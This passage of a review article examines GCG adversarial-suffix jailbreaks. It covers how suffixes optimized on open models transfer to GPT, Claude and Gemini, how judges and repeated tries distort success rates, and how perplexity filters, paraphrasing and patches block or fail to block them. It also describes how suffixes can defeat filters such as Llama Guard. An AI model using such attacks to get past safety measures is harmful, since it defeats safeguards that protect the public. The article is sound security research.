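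The trend is less clear than it looks in the last row of the table. GPT-4's lower overall rate is due in large part to the joined suffix, which succeeded more than three times as often on GPT-3.5 as on GPT-4. A model that asks what the user means has not answered the request, but it has not recognized the request as harmful and refused it either, and a shorter or cleaner suffix might have worked. The gap between the two Claude models is much larger, since the same suffix succeeded 37.6% of the time on claude-instant-1 and 1.8% on Claude 2. But claude-instant-1 was a light, cheap model and Claude 2 was Anthropic's best, so age is not the only difference. Zou and colleagues pointed out that a filter in Claude's chat interface may also have blocked some attacks, but the filter did not cover the API, which they seem to have used for the measured rates, judging by their settings.

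Because the suffixes transferred at all, the researchers concluded that some weakness of this kind may be normal in language models that learn from similar text, since Bard and Claude probably differ a lot from Vicuna in how their developers built and trained them. Ilyas and colleagues had given a similar explanation for images. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, and Claude 2 is hard to reconcile with it, since it presumably learned from much the same internet text as the others.

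### Reception

The *New York Times* covered the result on the day of publication. Metz (2023) reported that anyone could now get around the safety measures and use any of the leading chatbots to produce "nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information". Somesh Jha, a computer security researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Google, told him that the paper was "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink its safeguards. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had helped test GPT-4 before its release, said it showed how brittle the existing defences were. The companies said they were working to make their models more robust.

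Metz also connected the attack to a dispute over Meta's recent decision to let anyone download and use its language models, which critics worried would spread powerful AI without controls. The attack added a more specific worry, that people could use open models to develop attacks on closed ones. Fredrikson made the same point in the Carnegie Mellon University release, saying that people could attack even a closed model with a trillion parameters by studying smaller, freely available ones.

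At least one outsider, the programmer Simon Willison, checked the claim immediately. He wrote in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that he had tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT and that it had worked exactly as described. His test confirmed that the effect was real, but it covered only one string on the product that the paper had found easiest to attack, and it provided no evidence about Bard or Claude.

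Commentators discussed how many suffixes an attacker could make much more than how often each one worked. Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, observed that OpenAI could block the particular string he printed, but that there were infinitely many others. Zico Kolter, a co-author of the paper that reported the test, had similarly told Metz that an attacker could create as many of these attacks as they liked in a short time. Both were right about the supply of suffixes for open models, but a large supply is useful against closed models only if a reasonable share of the suffixes transfer, and the experiment had tried just three.

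As the story spread, reports left out the differences between the models. The Center for AI Safety, where Wang worked, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17* that safety controls were "almost useless" against the new attack. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could 'jailbreak' chatbots like Bard and GPT* described the set of suffixes as one command. *Wired*, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*, described a string that could defeat the defences of "several popular chatbots at once".

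The paper's title made this reading easy. Zou and colleagues meant "universal" to cover only requests, but "universal" and "transferable" together ordinarily suggest a suffix that works on everything. The slides for *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a Stanford talk by Wang, Zou and colleagues, reduced the method to attacking an open model and copying the result into public chatbots, followed by the joke that there was no third step. This fairly describes what the attacker does but leaves out how often the copied suffix works.

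Later researchers adopted the label and sometimes strengthened it. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a later paper on improving GCG, calls a suffix "inherently universal and transferable" even when the search used only one model and one request. The 2023 experiment on closed models could not have shown this, because every suffix in it came from at least two models and 25 requests. Even with multiple models and requests, the suffixes from Vicuna models alone succeeded on only 2.6% of requests to claude-instant-1 and on none to Claude 2.

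## Success rates on later closed models

In 2023, one suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried five suffixes on each request to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, and at least one worked on only 1.3% of requests. The gap between these figures doesn't by itself measure a decline, because the experiments used different requests, allowed different numbers of tries and counted success differently. Any of these differences can change a success rate by tens of percentage points, even on the same model.

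### What counts as a success

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A reply that contains none of them counts as a success, even if it is gibberish, changes the subject or refuses in other words. Many recent studies instead give the request and the reply to a language model, which judges whether the reply provides the harmful help.

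Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three judges. They ran eight attacks, including GCG, directly on three open-weight models with 50 requests from AdvBench. One judge was a phrase list. Another was a classifier that its developers had trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third was Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, which followed the scoring instructions of a benchmark called StrongREJECT. It marked whether a reply was a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0) and rated how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the reply was, each from 1 to 5. The score was

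(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8,

and a reply counted as a success if it scored above 0.5. A reply with 3 for both ratings scores exactly 0.5 and fails, so a vague half-answer is not enough.

The table shows how often GCG succeeded according to each judge, with the rate for the same requests without any attack in brackets.

| Model attacked directly | Phrase list | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
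|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 90% (30%) | 36% (4%) | 34% (24%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% (8%) | 24% (0%) | 28% (0%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 34% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 18% (0%) |

GCG's measured success rate on Vicuna was either nine in ten or about one in three, depending on the judge. The classifier and Qwen3-30B nearly agreed on Vicuna, but on Llama 2 one counted 2 successes and the other 9. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the replies, so they could not say which judge was right. They ran the experiment only once and did not claim that the differences were statistically significant.

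The gap was widest for a different attack, which translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored with the phrase list and 2.7% when judged by Qwen3-30B. The researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Tan and colleagues found a smaller gap for GCG on Llama-3.2-1B, with a success rate of 68.7% when judged by a phrase list and 39.9% when judged by GPT-4o. The phrase list failed on GPT-OSS-20B because the model rarely used stock refusal phrases in its written reasoning. A list that fits the models of 2023 may therefore count many refusals by newer models as successes, and so understate any decline in success rates.

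Phrase matching also depends on how much the target model writes. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that changing the maximum reply length could shift success rates by up to 30%. The team, which included Zou and Wang, also found at least nine ways of measuring success in earlier work on automated attacks. They fixed the reply length at 512 tokens and tested judges on three difficult kinds of reply: a refusal that turns into compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and a harmful answer to some other request. Many existing judges handled these poorly, so the team supplied its own classifier.

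Luo and Han later checked that classifier against their own reading of 500 replies. It agreed with them on 82.0% of replies from models without added defences and 90.0% of replies from models with them. GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed less often, at 81.4% and 84.7%. Luo and Han had already dropped phrase matching because it made frequent mistakes in trial runs. They deliberately included experiments with many doubtful labels in their sample, so the classifier is probably more accurate on ordinary replies. Even so, a few wrong labels could account for all of a 2% success rate, though they would barely change a rate of 98%.

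### Subtracting what the model does anyway

Models answer some supposedly harmful requests even without an attack. ΔASR corrects for this by taking the attack success rate (ASR) with the suffix and subtracting the rate without it, for the same requests, judge and number of tries. If a model answers 10% of requests without a suffix and 14% with one, ΔASR is 4 percentage points.

The success rate without a suffix depends heavily on the choice of requests. In the 2023 test, GPT-3.5 answered 1.8% of plain AdvBench requests. A version from June 2023 answered 16.5% of the standard requests in HarmBench, and one from January 2024 answered about 31% of the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors, a later set. The model may have become more willing to answer, but the newer sets probably also contain more requests that developers don't consider worth refusing. Luo and Han suspect that some entries in JBB-Behaviors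 no longer fall under developers' safety policies.

ΔASR still depends on the judge. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG raised Vicuna's attack success rate by 60 points according to the phrase list, 32 according to the classifier and only 10 according to Qwen3-30B, which counted nearly as many successes without the attack as with it.

The AdvBench requests of 2023 were also an easy test for a universal suffix because they were so similar. Mazeika and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates from AdvBench and counted only 58 distinct behaviours, compared with 510 in HarmBench. A suffix could do worse on HarmBench simply because its requests are more varied.

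### Repeated tries

Many papers count a request as a success if any of several tries works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If four independent suffixes each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In a more extreme example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries.

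Repeated tries on the same request are not independent. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at least one of Luo and Han's five suffixes worked on 12.7% of requests. Running the whole set three times raised this only to 15%, whereas independent runs would have raised it to about 33%. Some requests evidently succeed repeatedly while others almost never do. As a result, nobody can reliably convert a success rate for many tries into a rate for one, and a fair comparison has to allow the same number of tries.

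Repeated sampling also raises the success rate without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times, at an ordinary sampling temperature of 0.8. In the main experiment, with one reply per request, all three judges had counted zero successes. With 100 replies per request, at least one reply counted as a success for every request under the phrase list, for 80% of requests under the classifier and for 50% under Qwen3-30B. A person who read the replies put the figure at roughly 42%, by an informal standard. An attack that gets 100 tries per request should therefore exceed a success rate of 42–50% on this model before it is considered effective.

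Extra tries also create more chances for the judge to mistake a refusal for a success. If a model always refuses and each refusal has an independent 1% chance of being misjudged, the apparent success rate after 15 tries per request would be 14%.

### The rates since 2023

Three papers provide most of the figures in the table below. Mazeika and colleagues transferred GCG suffixes from open-weight models to eight closed ones. Their figures cover HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which are self-contained and similar to those in AdvBench. They averaged success over all attempts rather than counting the best of several, and each model always chose its most probable next token.

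Luo and Han used the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors and scored the responses with the HarmBench classifier. Two of their five suffixes came from the code that Zou and colleagues published, one from a new search on Vicuna-7B, and two from a new search on Llama-2-7B. They tried every suffix three times per request at a temperature of 1. The table gives the average chance that at least one of the five suffixes worked, next to the result of sending the request five times without a suffix.

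Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, used GCG as a baseline for their own attack. They optimized on Qwen3-8B, a recent open-weight model, and sent the resulting prompts to two closed models that reason before they answer. GPT-4 judged the replies, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 96% of the time.

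| Target version | Tested by | Source models | Judge | Tries | No suffix | With suffix | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | Mazeika and colleagues | open-weight models | HarmBench | 1 | 16.5% | 45.6% | +29.1 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Mazeika and colleagues | open-weight models | HarmBench | 1 | 10.0% | 14.0% | +4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nov. 2023 | Mazeika and colleagues | open-weight models | HarmBench | 1 | 35.0% | 55.8% | +20.8 |
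| GPT-4 Turbo, Nov. 2023 | Mazeika and colleagues | open-weight models | HarmBench | 1 | 7.0% | 21.0% | +14.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Jan. 2024 | Luo and Han | published suffixes, Vicuna, Llama 2 | HarmBench | 5 | 46.0% | 98.3% | +52.3 |
| GPT-4o, Aug. 2024 | Luo and Han | published suffixes, Vicuna, Llama 2 | HarmBench | 5 | 7.0% | 12.7% | +5.7 |
| o4-mini, 2025 | Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4 | not stated | not given | 2.0% | unknown |
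| Claude 1, 2023 | Mazeika and colleagues | open-weight models | HarmBench | 1 | 1.5% | 11.0% | +9.5 |
| Claude 2, July 2023 | Mazeika and colleagues | open-weight models | HarmBench | 1 | 0.0% | 1.2% | +1.2 |
| Claude 2.1, 2023 | Mazeika and colleagues | open-weight models | HarmBench | 1 | 0.0% | 1.1% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Luo and Han | published suffixes, Vicuna, Llama 2 | HarmBench | 5 | 5.0% | 1.3% | −3.7 |
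| Gemini Pro, 2023 | Mazeika and colleagues | open-weight models | HarmBench | 1 | 11.5% | 15.6% | +4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 | Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4 | not stated | not given | 2.7% | unknown |

Between its June and November 2023 versions, GPT-3.5 mainly became more willing to answer requests without a suffix. The success rate with a suffix rose from 45.6% to 55.8%, which suggests that the newer version was easier to attack. ΔASR, the increase over the rate without a suffix, fell from 29.1 to 20.8 points, which suggests the opposite. However, the November version already answered 35% of requests without a suffix, which left less room for an increase. As a share of the requests that each version refused without a suffix, the increase was almost unchanged, at about 35% in June and 32% in November.

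GPT-4 became easier to attack with suffixes between its June and November versions. The success rate with a suffix rose from 14.0% to 21.0%, while the rate without one fell from 10.0% to 7.0%, so ΔASR, the difference between the two, rose from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Getting better at refusing plain requests therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better at resisting suffixes.

HarmBench also has 100 contextual requests, which come with a passage of background text. On these requests, adding a suffix sometimes lowered the success rate. The June version of GPT-4 answered 52.0% of them without a suffix and 47.5% with one, and the November version of GPT-3.5 went from 62.0% to 54.5%. Over all 400 text requests in the benchmark, the June GPT-4 answered about 21% without any attack and 22.0% with GCG suffixes, so the suffixes added only about one percentage point.

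The suffixes' success rate on Claude fell sharply from version 1 to version 2 and did not change from 2 to 2.1. They hardly ever worked on Claude 2 in either the 2023 test or HarmBench, even though the two used different requests and judges. However, Mazeika and colleagues point out that Anthropic's and Google's APIs include filters that customers can't switch off, so the rates for Claude and Gemini reflect the whole service, not just the model. They knew of no such filters on the OpenAI models.

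On Claude Sonnet 4, requests succeeded less often with the suffixes than without them. With 15 tries per request, at least one try worked for 2% of requests with a suffix and 5% without. The difference is three requests, too small to show that the suffixes made the model more likely to refuse, but the results give no sign that they helped. On GPT-4o, the suffixes had a small effect: the rates were 15% with a suffix and 7% without, again with 15 tries per request in both conditions.

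In tests by Lin and colleagues, GCG succeeded on only 21.3% of requests to Qwen3-8B, the model it attacked directly. The researchers describe the transfer test as reusing successful prompts. Their percentages fit a set of 150 requests, which would mean 32 successes on Qwen3-8B, 3 on o4-mini and 4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If they sent only the 32 successful prompts to the closed models, 9% transferred to o4-mini and 13% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most of the attack's failures came on the source model, before the transfer test. They also used a single source model, an approach that had worked poorly for targeted attacks on images, so the low rates don't show how well a suffix optimized on several modern models would transfer.

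### How much of the fall a change of judge can explain

The 2023 judging rule counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. This was stricter than checking replies against a list of phrases but more lenient than requiring specific and convincing help. A judge with that stricter requirement would have produced lower success rates from the same replies.

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large this effect might be. Replacing the phrase list with Qwen3-30B as the judge divided GCG's success rate by about 2.6 on both Vicuna and Qwen3-8B, and by about 1.9 on Llama 2. In 2023, a single suffix worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4. Dividing that by 2.6, as a crude correction, gives 13%, almost exactly the rate for GPT-4o in the table. But 2.6 is probably too large a correction, because the 2023 judge was not a phrase list. GPT-4o was also tested with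 five suffixes per request instead of one, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. Some real decline from GPT-4 to GPT-4o therefore seems likely, though the stricter judge could account for a good part of the apparent drop of more than half.

Judge error cannot explain the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han sent both models the same 100 requests with the same five suffixes and used the same judge. The success rate was 98.3% on GPT-3.5 and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4, and the difference would still be very large if the judge had mislabelled one reply in five. HarmBench, which also used a single judge for both models, found a similar gap, with rates of 45.6% or more on GPT-3.5 and about 1% on Claude 2.

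Only the difference between models therefore clearly remains when the judge changes. The evidence for a decline over time within one company's products is weaker and varies by company. The success rate on Anthropic's best model was already close to zero in July 2023, so it had almost no room to fall. The rate on OpenAI's larger models went from about a third in March 2023 to 14.0% in June, 21.0% in November and 12.7% for GPT-4o, but the judge changed after the first figure, and the requests and number of tries changed before the last. The rate on Google's models fell from about a third for PaLM-2 to 15.6% for Gemini Pro, but the attack had eight chances per request on PaLM-2, and allowing for that would shrink this fall too. The rates on the 2025 reasoning models are lower still, at 2.0% and 2.7%, but they come from a different source model, which GCG had trouble attacking.

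### Whether newer generations are always harder to attack

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) tests whether each new generation of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, is harder to attack than the last. It covers four generations released between 2024 and 2026. An evolutionary program generated readable prompts that combined tricks such as role play, impersonation of an authority and encodings like Base64, and kept the best prompt for each combination of trick, encoding and type of harm. Because these prompts were not optimized suffixes, the results bear on suffixes only indirectly, as evidence about whether resistance to attack can get worse from one generation to the next.

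When the program attacked each generation of Gemma directly, it succeeded 59.4% of the time on the first, 45.5% on the second, 68.7% on the third and 33.9% on the fourth. Mitra then tried the prompts bred against each generation on the others. Prompts from other generations worked on Gemma 3 between 44% and 46% of the time, but on Gemma 4 only between 14% and 18%. Gemma 4 also resisted most of the prompts that had worked on Gemma 3. The program bred these prompts after Gemma 4's release, so its developers could hardly have blocked them one by one, and the improvement must be more general than a list of known attacks.

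The exact figures are uncertain. Mitra ran the program three times per model. The rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 was statistically significant without correction for multiple comparisons, but the larger fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was not significant. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so the changes may reflect size rather than generation. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the replies. When Mitra had a larger version of Llama check 52 of them, the two judges agreed on 96.2% of refusals but only weakly on which replies were harmful. In the copyright category, the small judge classified every reply as harmful, while the large one classified only half of them that way.

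Plain requests, sent without evolved prompts, had success rates only 7 to 14 points lower (the ΔASR), and those rates rose and fell in the same pattern across the generations. So most of the variation came from how readily each generation answered plain harmful requests, and the attack added a fairly similar amount each time. Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disturbed its safety training, but the fourth generation also accepts images and did much better. Changes in training data or method could explain the reversal equally well.

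### Differences between models and over time

The closest thing to a test of GCG suffixes on closed models released in 2026 comes from Luo and Han, who tried five suffixes from DSN ("Don't Say No"), a related attack that also optimizes on an open model but aims to suppress refusals. The suffixes came from Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. DSN is a reasonable stand-in for GCG because it did about as well on the older closed models with the same 15 tries: 94% against GCG's 99% on GPT-3.5, 13% against 15% on GPT-4o, and 2% for both on Claude Sonnet 4.

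On 200 requests from HarmBench, the DSN suffixes worked 2.0% of the time on the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4-mini and 28.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both are small, cheap models, and the researchers turned off reasoning in both. They don't report rates for the same requests without an attack, so Gemini might have answered some of them anyway. Still, suffixes optimized on two open models from 2023 may retain some effect on a closed model three years newer, and a recent release date does not guarantee a rate near zero.

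In trial runs on the most advanced closed models, Luo and Han found success rates close to zero for the attacks they tried, and they left these models out of the main experiments. They attribute the low rates to the companies' extensive internal safety mechanisms. They also note that a company may apply stricter filters to an account that repeatedly breaks its rules, as a researcher testing jailbreaks is bound to do. Rates measured from such an account may be lower than an attacker with a new account would get.

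Release dates explain the rates poorly, even within 2023. Claude 2, released in July of that year, almost completely resisted the suffixes. Four months later, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 that complied with more than half of the requests. The January 2024 version complied with nearly all of them when tested with five suffixes, two of which had been public since the original paper. That version was already permissive, complying with 46% of requests without suffixes over five tries, but the suffixes raised that rate by 52 percentage points.

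Whether a model's weights are secret doesn't explain how vulnerable it is to transferred suffixes either. In the HarmBench tests, the suffixes worked on 36.6% of standard requests to Qwen 72B Chat, an open-weight model, and on at least 45.6% of those to GPT-3.5. Qwen answered 8.5% without a suffix, so its ΔASR of about 28 points is also close to that of GPT-3.5. Nor does size explain the differences, since Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness across the models they tested.

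Success rates fell sharply when one model replaced another, as between Claude 1 and Claude 2, rather than gradually as the suffixes grew older. A company that replaces a model usually changes its training data, safety training and surrounding filters at the same time, so the success rates alone can't show which of these changes stopped the suffixes from working.

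## Patching after disclosure

Three explanations could account for the low success rates on later closed models. Developers may have patched their systems against the published attack. Their models may have become less similar to the open models on which researchers optimize suffixes. Or the models may have become robust, so that the attack fails even when optimized directly on them. All three could be partly true, and their relative importance may vary by company.

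### What each explanation predicts

| Suffix sent to the target | If developers only patched | If models differ more | If models are robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published suffix | fails | fails | fails |
| Fresh suffix, same method and source models | works | fails | fails |
| Fresh suffix, from a source made to resemble the target | works | works | fails |
| Suffix optimized directly on the target | works | works | fails |

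A published suffix should fail under every explanation, so its failure doesn't favour any of them. A better test of patching is to send published and fresh suffixes to the same version of a model at about the same time. If only the fresh ones work, the developer has probably blocked the published ones.

These predictions assume a narrow patch, such as a list of forbidden strings. A filter that rejects every message containing gibberish would stop new suffixes too. It would even stop suffixes optimized on the target model, unless the search took the filter into account. An outsider would see a vulnerable model behind such a filter as robust.

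### What the companies knew and said

Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working as a result. The paper came out on 27 July 2023, and Metz reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had learned of the attack earlier that week, so the companies had little time to act. The researchers published some suffixes and withheld others to limit misuse. On the project website, they wrote that providers can often patch handwritten jailbreaks easily, but that it was unclear whether providers could ever fully patch the behaviour their suffixes caused.

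None of the companies mentioned a specific fix in their statements to Metz. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, said that the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI said the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said that Bard already had important guardrails, which Google would keep improving.

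Willison (2023) tried a suffix on ChatGPT on the day of publication, and it still worked. He sent it through his own tool, so a block that applied only to ChatGPT's website might not have affected his test. About a week later, Popular Science reported that many of the published examples had stopped working. The article cites no test and presents this as a consequence of the disclosure, so it may only repeat the researchers' prediction.

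The most specific account came that December from Kolter (2023), in a talk to other researchers titled *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. He thought the companies had only added a regex, a rule that matches a pattern of characters, for the exact suffix that had appeared in an article about the work. He guessed they did this because so many people were sending that string. He had opened the talk by adding a different suffix to a request that ChatGPT normally refuses. The attack succeeded on the first try, though he had warned the audience that it worked only about half the time on GPT-3.5 and was harder on GPT-4.

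This is what we would expect from a narrow patch, but the evidence is limited. Kolter's demonstration used one suffix and one request, and he did not show the published suffix failing. The 2026 experiment by Luo and Han came close to a proper comparison by testing five suffixes, both published and new, but its combined rate doesn't show whether the published ones did worse.

### How a developer could block suffixes

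The simplest patch is to reject messages that contain a known suffix. This doesn't affect ordinary users, because nobody types such a string by accident. However, an attacker can get a new suffix that the filter won't catch by running the search again from a different random seed.

A perplexity filter is broader, since it looks for improbable text of any kind. The perplexity of a message of *n* tokens, calculated from the probabilities that a language model gives them, is

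exp(−[log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*xₙ* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*₋₁)] / *n*).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Suppose each token of an ordinary request has a probability of 1 in 10, and each token of a gibberish suffix has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Four ordinary tokens then have a perplexity of 10, and adding four suffix tokens raises the perplexity of the whole message to about 316. A filter with a threshold of 100 would reject the longer message.

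The same suffix is harder to detect in a long message. With 36 ordinary tokens and four suffix tokens, the whole message's perplexity is only about 20. A windowed filter avoids this problem by checking short stretches of the message separately. In this example, a window containing only the four suffix tokens would have a perplexity of 10,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter and three other defences within weeks of the original paper. They used GCG to optimize 20-token suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together, then measured how often the attack worked against each defence. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so the filter let all of those requests through and left the model to refuse them.

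The basic filter caught every suffix on four of the five models tested and 99% on the fifth. The windowed version, which checked ten tokens at a time, caught them all. But the basic filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed version about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting one harmless message in ten untenable. They suggested passing flagged messages to a second defence instead, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

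Paraphrasing is one candidate for that second defence. Another model rewrites the message before the chatbot sees it, which usually preserves the request but removes the suffix. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the rewriting, and it sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, which gave the attacker another obstacle. It also sometimes answered a harmless instruction instead of rewriting it, so the chatbot received the answer in place of the instruction.

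Retokenization, a milder change, leaves the text alone but randomly splits it into smaller tokens, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". It is meant to disrupt suffixes, which may depend on an exact sequence of tokens, while keeping ordinary text understandable to the model.

The table compares the three defences on the two source models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of ordinary instructions, and its win rate is the share of instructions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer.

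| Defence | Attack success, Vicuna | Attack success, Guanaco | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 96% | none |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | flags 15% of instructions on Vicuna, 16% on Guanaco |
| Paraphrasing | 5% | 33% | AlpacaEval performance about 10% lower, 15% on Guanaco |
| Retokenization | 52% | 52% | win rate falls from 54% to 48% on Vicuna, 53% to 49% on Guanaco |

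Without any suffix, Vicuna complied with 5% of the harmful requests and Guanaco with 31%, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. Paraphrasing helped little on Alpaca, a third model, which complied with 95% of the requests without a suffix and 88% of the paraphrased ones. Retokenization removed only part of the effect, which fits the 2023 finding that suffixes also worked on models that split text into entirely different tokens. Retokenization also made Vicuna slightly worse at refusing plain requests, with compliance rising from 6% to 11%.

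A developer can also train the model itself to refuse requests that carry known suffixes. Jain and colleagues could not generate enough suffixes for this because a single one can take hours to optimize. They used handwritten attacks instead, mixing them into a model's ordinary training data with a refusal as the correct answer. This gave almost no protection against optimized suffixes, which still succeeded 95–96% of the time, compared with 96% before. When they also penalized the model for the harmful answers in the data, it became unusable, repeating the same word over and over. These results do not show what training on freshly generated suffixes would do.

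An audience member at Kolter's talk asked about training on the suffixes. Kolter replied that an attacker with the weights would find a different suffix, but that suffixes made on an undefended model would no longer transfer in the simple way. The attacker might then have to distil a new source model from the defended one. Such a patch would produce the results that the table of predictions lists under growing difference between models, because the training makes the target differ from the source.

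### Whether a hidden filter is real protection

Zou and colleagues expected filters to fail. Attackers had beaten similar detectors for images by optimizing against the detector and the classifier together. Kolter described the same thing happening with text. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Kolter's team ran GCG on it the same day and found a suffix that made it label harmful requests as safe. Meta had not designed the tool to resist such attacks, and its public weights made the search easy.

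Jain and colleagues were more hopeful about filters whose details stay secret. They estimated that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, so a defence that makes the search even harder may be enough to deter a realistic attacker. GCG also performed poorly when they added low perplexity to its objective, and the suffixes stopped working before most of them could pass the windowed filter. Paraphrasing was easier to beat. Using Llama 2 as the paraphraser, they found text that it rewrote as the exact ten-token attack string they wanted. However, this required the paraphraser's weights, which an attacker on a closed service would not have.

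The dispute hardly matters for an attacker who only copies a suffix from an open model into a closed chatbot. That attacker has not optimized the suffix against the filter, and the 2023 results suggest that even a crude filter would stop nearly every standard GCG suffix.

### What is known about deployed systems

Zou and colleagues suspected a filter in Claude's chat interface, though not in its API, because Claude often produced no reply and the interface treated the message as inappropriate. A blank reply is fairly good evidence that something other than the model stopped the message, though Anthropic's statement to the *New York Times* did not mention a filter. In the paper's printed example, the word game that replaced key terms seemed to get past the filter. This suggests the filter looked for harmful content, since a perplexity filter would still have caught the gibberish.

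By the time of HarmBench in 2024, the API had filters too. Either Anthropic had added them since, or the earlier team had not noticed them. Kolter also believed Anthropic had taken whatever protected Claude 2 and applied it to Claude 1, which had become much more robust since his team's test. He didn't know what the change was, and he said some manual work could still break the model. HarmBench's lower attack success rate on Claude 1 fits his account, though it used different requests and a different judge.

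The best evidence of a broad patch to ChatGPT also comes from Kolter. Around October 2023, his team's attacks stopped working. ChatGPT would begin to write an answer, then break off and decline to continue. By December, at least one suffix worked again. Kolter inferred that OpenAI had added a model to check replies as ChatGPT wrote them, then removed it because it interfered with normal use to prevent a tiny number of bad cases, but he said he could not confirm any of this. If he was right, GPT-3.5 had been vulnerable all along and only the system around it had changed.

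*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) bases its conclusions about transfer on 13 open models. It doesn't rely on closed models because a company may have patched its model against these suffixes without telling anyone, and because outsiders don't know what filters or hidden instructions surround the model.

They did report some results on closed models for completeness, which are useful as a test of fresh suffixes. They ran GCG again on the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used, producing three new suffixes for each combination. The new suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo, as in 2023, but very little to GPT-4. They measured success on GPT-3.5 by checking for stock refusal phrases, which tends to overstate success, and they used the same 25 requests for testing as for optimizing the suffixes. Even with these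 limitations, the result makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 had a broad filter at the time of the test.

### How much patching explains

Some of the largest differences between models existed before any company could have responded to the paper. Claude 2 resisted nearly every request in the original test, which the researchers ran before they disclosed the attack. HarmBench measured a lower attack success rate on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 than the original test had on the March version, and the June version also came out a month before the disclosure. OpenAI could have added a filter around it later, but the HarmBench team knew of none.

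After the disclosure, a patch should have lowered the attack's success rates on OpenAI's models, but they rose between the June and November 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When OpenAI released the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, it had known about the method for about six months, and anyone could download the code. That version still complied with nearly every request when Luo and Han tried their five suffixes. If OpenAI patched GPT-3.5 at all, the patch was either too narrow to stop other suffixes, temporary, or limited to the ChatGPT website. OpenAI may also have decided that an old, cheap model was not worth patching. Kolter himself doubted that jailbreaks of the chatbots of the time did much harm, and thought that defending against them was probably not worthwhile.

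Because GPT-3.5 failed, OpenAI can't have made a lasting, general fix across all its models, but this doesn't show what the company did for its newer ones. Blocking known strings can't explain the results on GPT-4, because the new suffixes from Meade and colleagues mostly failed too, but a broad filter could. In the original test, GPT-4 responded to the longest suffix by asking what the user meant, so the gibberish was reaching the model in mid-2023. Whether it still reaches later models is unknown.

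An outsider could test for a perplexity filter by adding a jailbreak suffix to a harmless question. The filter would block the message, while a model that had only learned to refuse harmful requests would probably answer it. This test would miss a filter that screens the model's replies, since the reply would be harmless. A researcher therefore can't fully separate a closed model's own resistance from that of the system around it. Researchers can run an open-weight model without any filter.

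## What a suffix changes inside a model

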